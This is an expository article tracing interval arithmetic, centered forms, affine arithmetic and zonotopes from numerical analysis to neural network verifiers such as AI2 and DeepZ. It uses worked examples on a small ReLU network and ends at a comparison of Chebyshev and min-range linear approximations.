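# From Affine Arithmetic and Centered Forms to Zonotopes and Linear Bounds for Neural Networks

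## Interval bounds on a network and the classical ways of tightening them

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing checks inputs one at a time, so it can't cover a set that contains infinitely many. Most verifiers instead compute bounds. From a range for each input, they derive a range for the output that is certain to contain every value the network can produce. Numerical analysts have studied the same problem, for functions in general, since the 1960s. Their basic tool, interval arithmetic, computes with ranges [a, b] instead of numbers, and the ranges it yields are correct but often far too wide. Centered forms, affine arithmetic and several other techniques were developed to narrow them, and neural network verifiers now use close relatives of these techniques.

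### The verification task

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map a vector x to f(Ax + b). In a ReLU network, every f is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is a neuron, and the input z to its ReLU is its pre-activation.

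Robustness is easier to formalize than correctness, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. In Bollig's definition of robustness, for every input x in some chosen set and every x′ within a distance ε of x, the network must give its highest score to the same class for x′ as for x. Verifiers commonly work with a box, in which each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others.

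Let t be the class that the network assigns to the original image. The network is robust on the box if the margin y_t − y_j stays above zero for every other class j, so a positive lower bound on each margin proves robustness. Each margin is a linear combination of outputs, so we can append it to the network as a final layer. The task is then to compute, for a ReLU network with one output y and a box of inputs, an interval [L, U] that contains y(x) for every x in the box. Bounds with this property are called sound.

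Sampling cannot give sound bounds, because the smallest and largest outputs among a million random inputs span an interval inside the true range, and a proof needs an interval that encloses it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a tool that searches for the extremes of the output by sampling and optimization. Its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". In the competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, which reflects how serious such an error would be in certification or in a safety-critical controller.

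The exact range would settle every such question, but it is hard to compute. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with showing that robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction from the satisfiability problem 3-SAT. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers four neurons wide, deciding whether the output stays at or above 1/2 is coNP-complete. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. A complete verifier can take this long, but it settles every instance given enough time. An incomplete verifier computes sound bounds quickly and answers "unknown" when they are too wide to settle the question.

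### Intervals through a layer

Interval arithmetic replaces each operation on numbers with one on ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], their difference is [a − d, b − c], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. In an example from *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003), x is in [2, 4] and y is in [−3, 2], so their sum lies in [−1, 6] and their product in [−12, 8]. A computer must round each lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up, since otherwise a rounding error could leave a true value outside the interval.

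If the input box of a network layer has center c and a vector of radii r, the box for the pre-activations has center Ac + b and radii |A|r, where A is the weight matrix, b is the bias and |A| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Repeating these two steps layer by layer is called interval bound propagation, and it needs the least computation of all the methods. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) note in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* that the linear step gives the smallest possible box, so after one linear layer each neuron's interval, taken alone, is exact. Precision is lost at the next layer, which treats the neurons as though they could vary independently within these intervals.

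The bounds l and u also determine how hard a neuron is to handle. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns its input unchanged on the whole box, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear there, and the neuron is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, because its input may take either sign on the box. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of linear pieces to consider, which is why exact methods can take exponential time. Loose bounds in an early layer can make neurons count as unstable even though their inputs never cross zero on the box.

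### Why the intervals come out too wide

Interval subtraction uses only the ranges of its two operands. For x in [2, 5], it therefore evaluates x − x as [−3, 3], which would be correct for two unrelated quantities with that range. This is called the dependency problem. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give a less artificial example, x(10 − x) on [3, 5]. The factor 10 − x lies in [5, 7], so interval multiplication gives [15, 35]. But 10 − x is large when x is small, so the endpoints 15 and 35 combine values that never occur together. The true range is [21, 25], a fifth as wide.

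The wrapping effect is the geometric form of the same problem. A box has sides parallel to the axes, and a linear map generally tilts it. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give the example of a unit square rotated by 45 degrees. The smallest axis-parallel box around the rotated square has radii larger by a factor of √2. Eight such rotations return the square to its original position, but a computation that encloses it in a new box after each rotation ends with radii 16 times too large.

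This repetition occurs in deep networks. Krukowski and colleagues analyze layers whose matrices are random rotations or reflections of n-dimensional space, which preserve lengths. Interval propagation multiplies the radii by about √(2n/π) at every layer, whereas the radii of the tightest box around the true output set grow by about that factor in total, regardless of the number of layers. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the radii of the tightest box have grown about eightfold and those of the computed box about 32,000-fold.

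The theorem concerns linear layers without ReLU, and trained weights are not random rotations, so it does not predict how much precision intervals lose on a real classifier. In the same paper's experiments on image classifiers with ordinary training, interval propagation soon returned ranges of width 1 for an output probability, which give no information, while affine arithmetic still gave usable ranges. The gap shrank when training had penalized wide interval bounds, and shrank further as the perturbations used in that training grew, so the looseness of interval bounds depends partly on the network. However, networks trained this way are harder to train to good accuracy.

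The competition offers some weaker evidence. Agate, an early-stage tool that combined plain interval propagation with splitting the input box, finished last of thirteen in Ladner and colleagues' ranking. This result deserves little weight, because a late bug also spoiled Agate's counterexamples. The better-placed tools carry more than a box from layer to layer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds, and PyRAT and CORA, in third and sixth place, propagate zonotopes, which are convex bodies that can record correlations between neurons.

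Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, distinguishes three kinds of overestimation. Wrapping comes with deeply nested operations. Cancellation occurs when a sum or difference is much smaller than its terms but the widths of the terms still add up. Dependence is the general case, which includes the other two. A network is prone to wrapping because it is deep, to cancellation because its weights have mixed signs, and to dependence because each input reaches the output along many paths.

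### A small network to compare methods on

All of this already happens in a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Its true range follows from going through the four combinations of linear pieces.

- Where x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both pre-activations are nonnegative and y = 2x₁, which runs from 0 to 2.
- Where x₂ ≥ |x₁|, only the first ReLU can be positive and y = x₁ + x₂, again between 0 and 2.
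- Where −x₂ ≥ |x₁|, the same holds for the other neuron and y = x₁ − x₂, with the same range.
- Where −x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both ReLUs output zero and y = 0.

So the true range is [0, 2]. The network reaches the value 2 along the whole edge x₁ = 1.

Interval arithmetic correctly gives [−2, 2] for each pre-activation and shows that both neurons are unstable. Each ReLU then has the range [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for their sum. The sum cannot reach 4, because both ReLUs would have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. In the plane of the two pre-activations, the pairs that can occur again fill a tilted square, with vertices (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) and area 8. Interval arithmetic replaces it with the upright square of area 16, which adds impossible points such as (2, 2). Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 3. This is true, but with an upper bound of 4 the verifier can only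 return "unknown".

The kinks cause only part of this overestimation. If we move the box so that x₁ lies in [2, 4] and x₂ stays in [−1, 1], both neurons are stable, the network is y = 2x₁, and its range is [4, 8]. Interval arithmetic still returns [2, 10], because x₂ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and the two contributions do not cancel. Any method that tracks x₂ through the linear steps computes this range exactly, but on the original box it must also handle the ReLUs.

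### Measuring the excess

The excess width is the width of the computed range minus the width of the true range. It is 2 for the example network on its original box and 16 for x(10 − x) on [3, 5]. Every reasonable method does better on smaller boxes, so how fast the excess disappears as the box shrinks is a better measure of a method than the excess on a single box.

Neumaier makes this precise. Fix a function and a large reference box. A method has approximation order s if there is a constant C such that, for every box of maximal width h ≤ 1 inside the reference box,

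excess width ≤ C · h^s.

The constant may depend on the function and the reference box, but not on h or the position of the small box. Under mild conditions, interval evaluation has order 1, and centered forms have order 2 for smooth functions. A centered form encloses a function by its value at a center plus an interval factor times the distance from that center.

In the running example, interval evaluation of x(10 − x) on an interval of width h ≤ 2 centered at 4 has an excess width of exactly 8h, which is 16 on [3, 5] and 1.6 on [3.9, 4.1]. The true width also shrinks in proportion to h, so the computed range stays five times as wide as the true range however small the interval becomes. A centered form of the same function around 4 is 24 + (x − 4)(6 − x). Evaluating it with interval arithmetic gives [21, 27] on [3, 5] and [23.79, 24.21] on [3.9, 4.1], where the true range is [23.79, 24.19].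 The excess width is now h²/2, so an interval ten times narrower has a hundredth of the excess.

Order describes the excess only as the box width h shrinks to zero. Neumaier notes that over wide boxes a centered form usually overestimates badly and may even do worse than plain interval evaluation. Near a stationary point the true range is itself only of size h², so an excess of that size is still large by comparison. Going beyond order 2 meets a complexity barrier much like the one for networks, since estimating ranges over boxes of width h to within an error of order h² is NP-hard, a result Neumaier credits to Kreinovich.

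For ReLU networks, the important clause in the definition is the one about location. If the box shrinks around a fixed center where no pre-activation is zero, every neuron eventually becomes stable and the network is linear on the box, so a method that handles linear functions exactly has no excess width. But the definition also covers boxes that straddle a kink at every scale, and Neumaier insists on this because subdivision produces pieces everywhere in the domain. For the example network with both inputs in [−h/2, h/2], the true range is [0, h] and the interval result is [0, 2h], so the excess width is h. Halving the box halves both ranges, so the computed range is still twice as wide as the true one.

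### The classical remedies

Most of the ideas for reducing the excess are decades old. Alefeld's *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis* describes Moore's 1966 book as the first collection of results on interval analysis and traces many well-known facts back to it. *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) credits the same book with the mean value form, the centered form whose interval factor encloses the derivative. Other methods store correlations explicitly. *Affine Arithmetic* (de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2002) says that Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993, and names Hansen's 1975 scheme as a related method.

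| Remedy | Origin | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | Moore, 1960s | Rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so that rounding errors cannot break soundness |
| Subdivision | Moore, 1960s | Cuts the input box into pieces, bounds each piece and takes the union |
| Centered forms | Moore, 1966 | Enclose the function by its value at a center plus an interval factor times the distance from it |
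| Generalized interval arithmetic | Hansen, 1975 | Carries linear expressions in the inputs, with intervals as coefficients |
| Monotonicity tests | In use by the late 1970s | Where a derivative keeps one sign, evaluate that variable only at its endpoints |
| Interval slopes | Alefeld; Krawczyk and Neumaier, 1980s | Replace the derivative in a centered form by a narrower enclosure of difference quotients |
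| Affine arithmetic | Comba and Stolfi, 1993 | Writes each quantity as a center plus weighted noise symbols that other quantities can share |

Outward rounding is the only method in the table that makes intervals wider, though only slightly, and without it none of the other bounds is a proof on a real computer. The other methods had no settled ranking, even for smooth functions. When Neumaier reviewed the field in 2002, affine arithmetic had been compared numerically only with plain interval evaluation, not with centered forms with slopes, and he declined to judge between affine arithmetic and centered forms.

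Some of the guarantees behind these methods do not cover ReLU, because it has a kink at zero. Its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 there, so any enclosure of the derivative over an interval with zero in its interior, however narrow, must contain both values. The order-2 result for centered forms assumes smoothness. For affine arithmetic, Stolfi and de Figueiredo require the error of each nonlinear step to shrink quadratically if the operation is twice differentiable, which ReLU is not. Subdivision and outward rounding need no derivatives, but subdivision takes a great deal of computation when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. Whether and by how much each method still tightens the bounds on a ReLU network therefore depends on how it handles unstable neurons.

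## Representing a set of activations with shared noise symbols

Interval arithmetic loses precision between layers because a box cannot record that two neurons depend on the same input. Affine arithmetic records this dependence by representing each quantity as a linear expression in a common set of variables. Two quantities are correlated when their expressions share a variable.

### Affine forms and the fundamental invariant

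An affine form represents a quantity x as

x̂ = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₙεₙ.

The number a₀ is the central value, and a₁ to aₙ are the partial deviations. The ε's are noise symbols, variables known only to lie in [−1, 1]. Each represents an independent source of uncertainty, and its coefficient gives the size of its effect on x. Stolfi and de Figueiredo distinguish external sources, such as the range of an input, from internal ones, such as an approximation during the computation.

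We convert an interval [l, u] to an affine form by taking its midpoint as the central value and half its width as the coefficient of a new noise symbol. The range of a form is a₀ ± (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), the smallest interval that contains all its values. Converting a form to this interval loses the form's correlations with other forms. For example, if x lies in [2, 5], its form is 3.5 + 1.5ε₁, and subtracting this form from itself gives exactly zero. But if we reduce x to an interval and convert it back, it receives a new symbol ε₂, and the difference 1.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂ has the range [−3, 3]. A verifier can therefore use intervals to find unstable neurons, but it should pass the forms themselves to the next layer.

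Soundness depends on what Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the fundamental invariant. Between any two operations, a single assignment of values in [−1, 1] to the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity. In a verifier, the true values are those that the network computes on one particular input from the box. The assignment may differ between inputs, but for each input a single assignment must work for all the neurons at once. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that each neuron, taken alone, stays within its range.

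### Why the joint range is a zonotope

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate this with the pair

x̂ = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄,

ŷ = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

The partial deviations of x add up to 9 in absolute value and those of y to 4, so x lies in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14]. These intervals alone allow every point of an 18 by 8 rectangle, but the two forms share ε₁ and ε₄. For x to reach 29, ε₁ must be −1 and both ε₃ and ε₄ must be 1, which leaves y = 11 + ε₂, between 10 and 12. For y to reach 14, ε₄ would have to be −1, so the corner (29, 14) is impossible.

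The points that remain possible fill an octagon. Four of its vertices are (29, 10), (29, 12), (23, 14) and (19, 14), and the other four are their reflections through the center (20, 10). Its area is 100, compared with 144 for the rectangle.

We can build the octagon one symbol at a time. With the other symbols at zero, varying ε₁ from −1 to 1 moves the point along a segment through the center, from (24, 12) to (16, 8). Varying ε₂ as well moves this segment up and down by 1, which produces a parallelogram, and ε₃ and ε₄ then sweep the parallelogram along two further directions. Each symbol contributes a pair of parallel sides, so n symbols give a polygon with at most 2n sides.

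A set built this way, in any number of dimensions, is a zonotope, which is convex and symmetric about its center. The affine forms of a layer with 200 neurons describe a zonotope in 200-dimensional space. It may have an enormous number of vertices, but a verifier never needs to list them because it stores the zonotope as a vector of central values and a matrix of coefficients, with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol.

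### Affine layers without loss

For constants α, β and ζ, affine arithmetic computes αx + βy + ζ by combining the two forms coefficient by coefficient. With the pair above, x − 2y becomes −2ε₂ + 2ε₃ + 5ε₄, whose range is [−9, 9]. The symbol ε₁ cancels because it shifts x by twice as much as y. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges [11, 29] and [6, 14], so it returns the wider range [−17, 17].

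A network layer does this for all its neurons together. If c is the vector of central values and G the matrix of coefficients, the pre-activations have central values Ac + b and coefficients AG, where A is the weight matrix and b the bias. Apart from rounding, the new zonotope is exactly the image of the old one. This avoids both kinds of widening from the previous section. Identities such as x − x = 0 and 3x − x = 2x hold, so the dependency problem does not arise, and a tilted set stays tilted instead of being wrapped in a new box.

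For an input box with radii r and two successive linear layers with weight matrices A₁ and A₂, interval arithmetic gives output radii |A₂||A₁|r, while affine arithmetic gives |A₂A₁|r. The affine bounds can be tighter because positive and negative contributions along different paths cancel in the product A₂A₁ before we take absolute values.

In the example network, the inputs are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the two pre-activations are ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. Each has the range [−2, 2], as before, but together they describe the tilted square of area 8 exactly, without impossible points such as (2, 2). On the shifted box, where x₁ = 3 + ε₁, the pre-activations are 3 + ε₁ + ε₂ and 3 + ε₁ − ε₂. Both stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is 6 + 2ε₁. This gives the true range, [4, 8], whereas interval arithmetic gave [2, 10].

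Sharing noise symbols can decide whether a robustness proof succeeds. An exercise in Goubault and Putot's *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* uses a classifier with the same first layer. Its two outputs are the sum and the difference of the hidden neurons, and the first must stay larger than the second for all x₁ in [0.7, 1.3] and x₂ in [−0.3, 0.3]. Intervals give [0.8, 3.2] for the first output and [−1.2, 1.2] for the second, which overlap, so the proof fails. The affine forms of the outputs are 2 + 0.6ε₁ and 0.6ε₂. The first minus the second is at least 0.8, so the network is robust on this box.

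An iteration by Rump and Kashiwagi shows the effect over several layers. They start from the square [−1, 1]² and repeatedly apply the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5). The map turns the square and, in the long run, shrinks it by a factor of about 0.87 per step. Their plot of the affine result shows parallelograms that rotate and become smaller. Intervals applied to the same iteration grow instead:

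| Steps | Radii of the range, affine forms | Radii, intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.75 and 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 0.69 | 2.56 and 1.81 |
| 7 | 0.54 and 0.44 | 4.51 and 3.19 |

The two methods still agree after one step. After that, the interval radii grow by roughly a fifth per step, although the true set shrinks toward a point.

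Affine forms take more computation than intervals. An interval analysis stores one vector of radii, while an affine analysis stores a column for each noise symbol, and the layer multiplies every column by A. If all 784 pixels of a small grayscale image may vary, the analysis starts with 784 columns, and unstable neurons add more. Rump and Kashiwagi also used Gaussian elimination to solve a random system of 20 linear equations with slightly uncertain coefficients. The affine bounds were narrower than the interval bounds by a median factor of about two million, but took 1.6 seconds to compute, compared with 0.07 seconds for the interval bounds.

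### Approximation errors with symbols of their own

A nonlinear operation generally takes us outside the affine forms. Affine arithmetic then replaces the operation by an affine approximation and adds a term for the error, with a new noise symbol. Take the product of x̂ = 30 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ and ŷ = 20 + 3ε₁ + ε₃, another example from Stolfi and de Figueiredo. Multiplying out gives the affine part 600 + 10ε₁ + 40ε₂ + 30ε₃ and a remainder (−4ε₁ + 2ε₂)(3ε₁ + ε₃). The factors of the remainder are at most 6 and 4 in absolute value, so the remainder lies within ±24, and the result is

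600 + 10ε₁ + 40ε₂ + 30ε₃ + 24ε₄.

Its range is [496, 704]. The true range is [528, 675], and interval arithmetic gives [384, 864].

The remainder is a function of ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, but the form does not record this, so later steps treat ε₄ as independent of them. Apart from rounding, all the looseness of affine arithmetic comes from losing this dependence.

Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic uses linear expressions with intervals as coefficients. De Figueiredo and Stolfi explain that it merges internal errors with the uncertainties of the inputs, whereas affine arithmetic keeps them separate, so that an error from one step can cancel in a later one.

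Suppose a program computes the product p above, then p + x and p − y, and finally subtracts the second from the first. The true result is x + y. In affine arithmetic, both intermediate forms contain the term 24ε₄, so it cancels in the subtraction and the final range, [46, 54], is exact. If the program had recorded the error as an interval of ±24, the subtraction would have combined two such intervals into one of ±48. Interval coefficients behave the same way, because their widths add under subtraction.

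The joint ranges also differ, and those from interval coefficients need not be convex. If x = t and y = [1, 2]·t for t in [−1, 1], the possible pairs (x, y) form two triangles that meet at the origin. The affine version, y = 1.5t + 0.5ε₂, covers a parallelogram with twice their total area. Affine arithmetic can therefore be looser than interval coefficients at a single step, and whether it does better overall depends on how much cancels in later steps.

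The error from approximating one unstable ReLU reaches every neuron of the next layer, usually with positive weights in some and negative weights in others. If the error has its own noise symbol, these contributions can cancel when a later layer combines those neurons.

### From dynamical systems and programs to networks

Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, came to zonotopes through a different problem. The goal was to compute guaranteed bounds on a small set of starting points as a map is applied to it thousands of times. For a nonlinear map, the method takes the affine image of the current zonotope and adds a box large enough to hold the linearization error. It does this by multiplying the coefficients by a matrix T and appending columns for the error. Each appended column corresponds to a new noise symbol.

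One of Kühn's tests repeats a cycle of six shears and stretches of the plane that together return every point to where it started. The best general-purpose method of the time encloses the set in a suitably rotated rectangle at each step. This rectangle doubles in size with every cycle, so after 1,000 steps it is too large by a factor of about 10⁵⁰. With a small new error added at every step, zonotopes made of at most 20 segments showed no visible overestimation over the same 1,000 steps.

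Kühn wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had yet used zonotopes in numerical analysis, and he cited neither Stolfi nor Hansen. Comba and Stolfi had presented affine arithmetic five years earlier at a computer graphics conference. The two discoveries were probably independent, although the missing citations don't prove it.

Affine arithmetic reached neural networks through program analysis. Around 2006 Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot began to use affine forms to bound the values that variables can take in numerical software. Affine arithmetic has no operations for a program's branches and loops. Those operations come from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving properties of all runs of a program at once.

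Abstract interpretation works with abstract elements, which are finite descriptions of possibly infinite sets. Boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra are examples, and each such family is an abstract domain. If γ(a) is the set that the element a describes, an abstract transformer for a function f is an operation f# on descriptions. It is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every a.

Sound transformers can be chained, so a sound transformer for each kind of layer is enough for a whole network. Two more operations, meet and join, handle branches. The meet of an element with a condition, such as x ≥ 0, describes at least the points of the set that satisfy the condition. The join of two elements describes at least their union, and the analysis needs it where two branches of a program merge.

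The union of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, and neither is the part of a zonotope on one side of a line. In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010), Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot point out that an intersection has no best enclosing zonotope. Any implementation has to choose among several that are not comparable.

An earlier paper by the same three people, *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (2009), gives a simple rule for the join. The range of the joined form is the smallest interval that contains both ranges. For each noise symbol, the joined form keeps whichever of the two old coefficients is smaller in magnitude, or zero if their signs differ. A new join symbol εᵤ covers the rest of the range. For example, joining 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂, with range [0, 6], and 1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂, with range [−2, 4], gives 2 + ε₂ + 3εᵤ, with range [−2, 6]. The joined form loses the correlation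 through ε₁ and keeps a coefficient of 1 on ε₂, half the larger of the original two.

Taylor1+ implements this domain in APRON, an open-source library of abstract domains. Goubault and Putot (2009) report that Fluctuat, a program analyzer applied to industrial code, uses a version extended to floating-point errors.

The benchmarks in the Taylor1+ paper include a digital filter from an industrial test case, a loop in which each output depends linearly on eight earlier ones. The true output stays within [−0.20, 1.20]. Analysis with boxes gave no finite bound, and Ghorbal and colleagues stopped the computation with general polyhedra after 24 hours. Taylor1+ took half a second to return [−3.81, 4.81], which is about six times as wide as the true range. On a smaller filter, the polyhedra computation finished and gave much tighter bounds than Taylor1+, so the advantage of zonotopes is due to speed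 as much as precision.

### AI2 and its join-based ReLU

In 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied this framework to neural networks in a verifier called *AI2*. They write a network as a sequence of affine maps and case distinctions. A ReLU on neuron i is a case distinction that leaves the vector of activations unchanged if xᵢ ≥ 0 and sets its ith coordinate to zero if xᵢ < 0. AI2 can then analyze the network as a program without loops, using any domain that has affine transformers, meets and joins.

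For an unstable neuron, the ReLU step on a zonotope goes as follows.

1. Cut the zonotope at xᵢ = 0 by taking its meet with xᵢ ≥ 0 and with xᵢ < 0. One way of doing this is to narrow the ranges of the noise symbols as far as the condition permits.
2. Leave the first part unchanged, and set the ith coordinate of the second part to zero.
3. Join the two parts into one zonotope, and go on to the next neuron.

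Both the cut and the join can add points that the network never produces. In the paper's worked example, the zonotope after the ReLU still contains points whose first coordinate is negative, so AI2 could not prove from this zonotope that the output of a ReLU is at least zero.

How much the step loses depends on the join. In the example network, the pre-activations ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂ fill the tilted square. Because ε₁ + ε₂ can have either sign for almost any value of ε₁ or ε₂, narrowing the noise symbols doesn't shrink either part, and both are still the whole square after the cut. Setting the first coordinate of the second part to zero flattens it into the vertical diagonal of the square, and the smallest zonotope that contains both parts is the square itself. The second ReLU also leaves the square unchanged. Summing the two coordinates over the square then gives y in [−2, 2].

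This proves y ≤ 3, which interval arithmetic could not do, but it also allows negative outputs, which interval arithmetic rules out. Intersecting the two results gives the true range [0, 2], although we could not expect the intersection to be exact on a less symmetric network.

The join rule of Taylor1+ gives a much worse bound. After the first ReLU, the first coordinate is either ε₁ + ε₂ or 0, and the rule drops both the ε₁ and ε₂ terms and returns 2εᵤ. The second coordinate is handled in the same way with another join symbol, so y is only bounded by [−4, 4].

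In exchange, the Taylor1+ rule preserves the fundamental invariant, which means its result remains valid together with the forms x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂ for the inputs. The square lacks this property, since at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the square's form for y, 2ε₁, equals −2. The square is sound only as a description of which activation vectors can occur. This is enough to satisfy the definition of a sound transformer and to compute output bounds, but we can no longer use the noise symbols to identify which input produced which output.

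AI2 can keep up to N separate zonotopes to lose less precision in the joins. It merges two only when there are more than N, choosing the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centers.

Gehr and colleagues tested robustness against brightening, in which every pixel above a threshold 1 − δ may independently rise to any value up to 1. They used ten images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), and six values of δ, giving 60 properties per network. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 properties and single zonotopes proved 43. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, boxes proved 25 and single zonotopes proved 35. General polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks.

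In a speed comparison with a limit of one hour per property, Reluplex, a complete verifier, proved 3 of the 60 properties on a network with six layers of 200 neurons, and AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes proved 57. AI2 also handled convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support, taking at most a minute and a half per property on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. However, brightening is a rather favorable test because only the bright pixels of an image can change, 84 of them in one of the paper's examples, so the analysis starts with few noise symbols.

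Later in 2018, a group that included three of AI2's developers presented DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues). The paper describes AI2's ReLU step as imprecise and slow because it relies on a computationally demanding join. DeepZ avoids cuts and joins by replacing each unstable ReLU with a straight line and representing the error with a new noise symbol, as affine arithmetic does for any nonlinear function. On a small MNIST network, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and considerably more precise.

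The reference lists trace the representation from affine arithmetic through program analysis to neural networks. The Taylor1+ paper credits affine forms to Comba and Stolfi's 1993 paper and cites Kühn only for ways of limiting the number of noise symbols. Slides on Fluctuat by Goubault, Putot and Védrine from 2012 also name Stolfi, and appear to reuse the pair of forms with the central values 20 and 10. The original papers had dropped out of the reference lists by the time the representation reached neural networks. AI2 takes its zonotope domain from the Taylor1+ paper and its meet from the 2010 paper on intersections, and cites nothing by Stolfi. Singh and colleagues say that the domain builds on affine arithmetic, but their reference for it is also the Taylor1+ paper.

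### Zonotopes in current verifiers

Several newer representations extend zonotopes to address AI2's difficulty with cutting a set at zero. Goubault and Putot's course describes star sets, which add linear constraints on the noise symbols. Cutting a star set at zero just adds another constraint, so the cut is exact. Hybrid zonotopes also contain symbols that can take only the values −1 and 1. They can represent the output set of a ReLU network exactly, but a hybrid zonotope with k such symbols represents a union of up to 2ᵏ pieces, so exact verification remains difficult.

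Zonotopes can also bound the probability that a network's output has a given property. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the input box into pieces, assign a probability to each, and propagate a zonotope from each piece through the network. The lower bound is the total probability of the pieces whose output certainly has the property, and the upper bound is the total for those whose output possibly has it.

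One output of their test network computes the same function as the example network, but on a wider box with x₁ in [−2, 2]. For uniformly distributed inputs, the true probability that y is at least 2 is 1/4. With the range of each input divided into 100 parts, their zonotope method bounds this probability between 0.25 and 0.26. A method that propagates intervals with probabilities attached bounds it between 0.05 and 0.52. They also applied the zonotope method to ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs each. The computation needed for finer divisions grows quickly with the number of inputs, so the approach does not carry over directly to images.

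For ordinary yes-or-no verification, zonotopes were still competitive in 2026, as the placings of PyRAT and CORA in that year's competition show.

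## Choosing the linear approximation of a ReLU

Affine arithmetic is exact on linear layers, so the precision of a zonotope verifier depends on how it handles unstable neurons. DeepZ replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line, and many lines would be sound. Numerical analysts already had two standard ways of choosing a line, and DeepZ's formulas match one for ReLU and the other for the sigmoid.

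### A line and an error term

Suppose an affine form x̂ has the range [a, b] and we need a form for f(x). Rump and Kashiwagi describe an approximation by three numbers p, q and Δ such that

|px + q − f(x)| ≤ Δ for every x in [a, b].

The new form is px̂ + q + Δε, where ε is a noise symbol that no other form contains. For each x, some value of ε in [−1, 1] makes this form equal to f(x), so the fundamental invariant still holds. The new form keeps the noise symbols of x̂, with their coefficients multiplied by p. The slope p therefore determines how much of the correlation with other neurons is kept, and Δ measures how much uncertainty loses its link to the existing noise symbols. In the plane, the pairs (x, f(x)) lie in a parallelogram with two vertical sides of length 2Δ.

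We could also give each noise symbol its own coefficient instead of multiplying them all by the same p. Stolfi and de Figueiredo rule this out for simplicity and speed, which leaves only a slope and an offset to choose. This choice affects the size of the error. To enclose √x on [0.25, 1.75], they first use the line 0.5x + 0.4, which has an error of 0.15. The best line, 0.5486x + 0.4093, has an error of 0.0466, less than a third as large.

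### Chebyshev and min-range lines

The Chebyshev approximation is the line with the smallest possible Δ. If f is convex or concave on [a, b], its slope is that of the chord between the endpoints of the graph:

p = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).

Let ξ be the point where the derivative of f equals p. The tangent at ξ is parallel to the chord, and the Chebyshev line runs halfway between the two:

q = (f(a) + f(ξ) − p(a + ξ)) / 2 and Δ = |f(ξ) − f(a) − p(ξ − a)| / 2.

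The min-range approximation has a different aim. Its result must have exactly the range of f on [a, b]. If f is monotone as well as convex or concave, we take p to be the derivative at whichever endpoint has the flatter graph, and set

q = (f(a) + f(b) − p(a + b)) / 2 and Δ = |f(b) − f(a) − p(b − a)| / 2.

Rump and Kashiwagi compare the two on 1/x for x in [1, 2], where the true range is [0.5, 1]. The last row of the table adds a step, x + 2/x, whose true range is [2.83, 3].

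| | Chebyshev | Min-range |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.457 − 0.5x | 1.125 − 0.25x |
| Error Δ | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| Range for 1/x | [0.41, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Range for x + 2/x | [2.83, 3] | [2.5, 3.5] |

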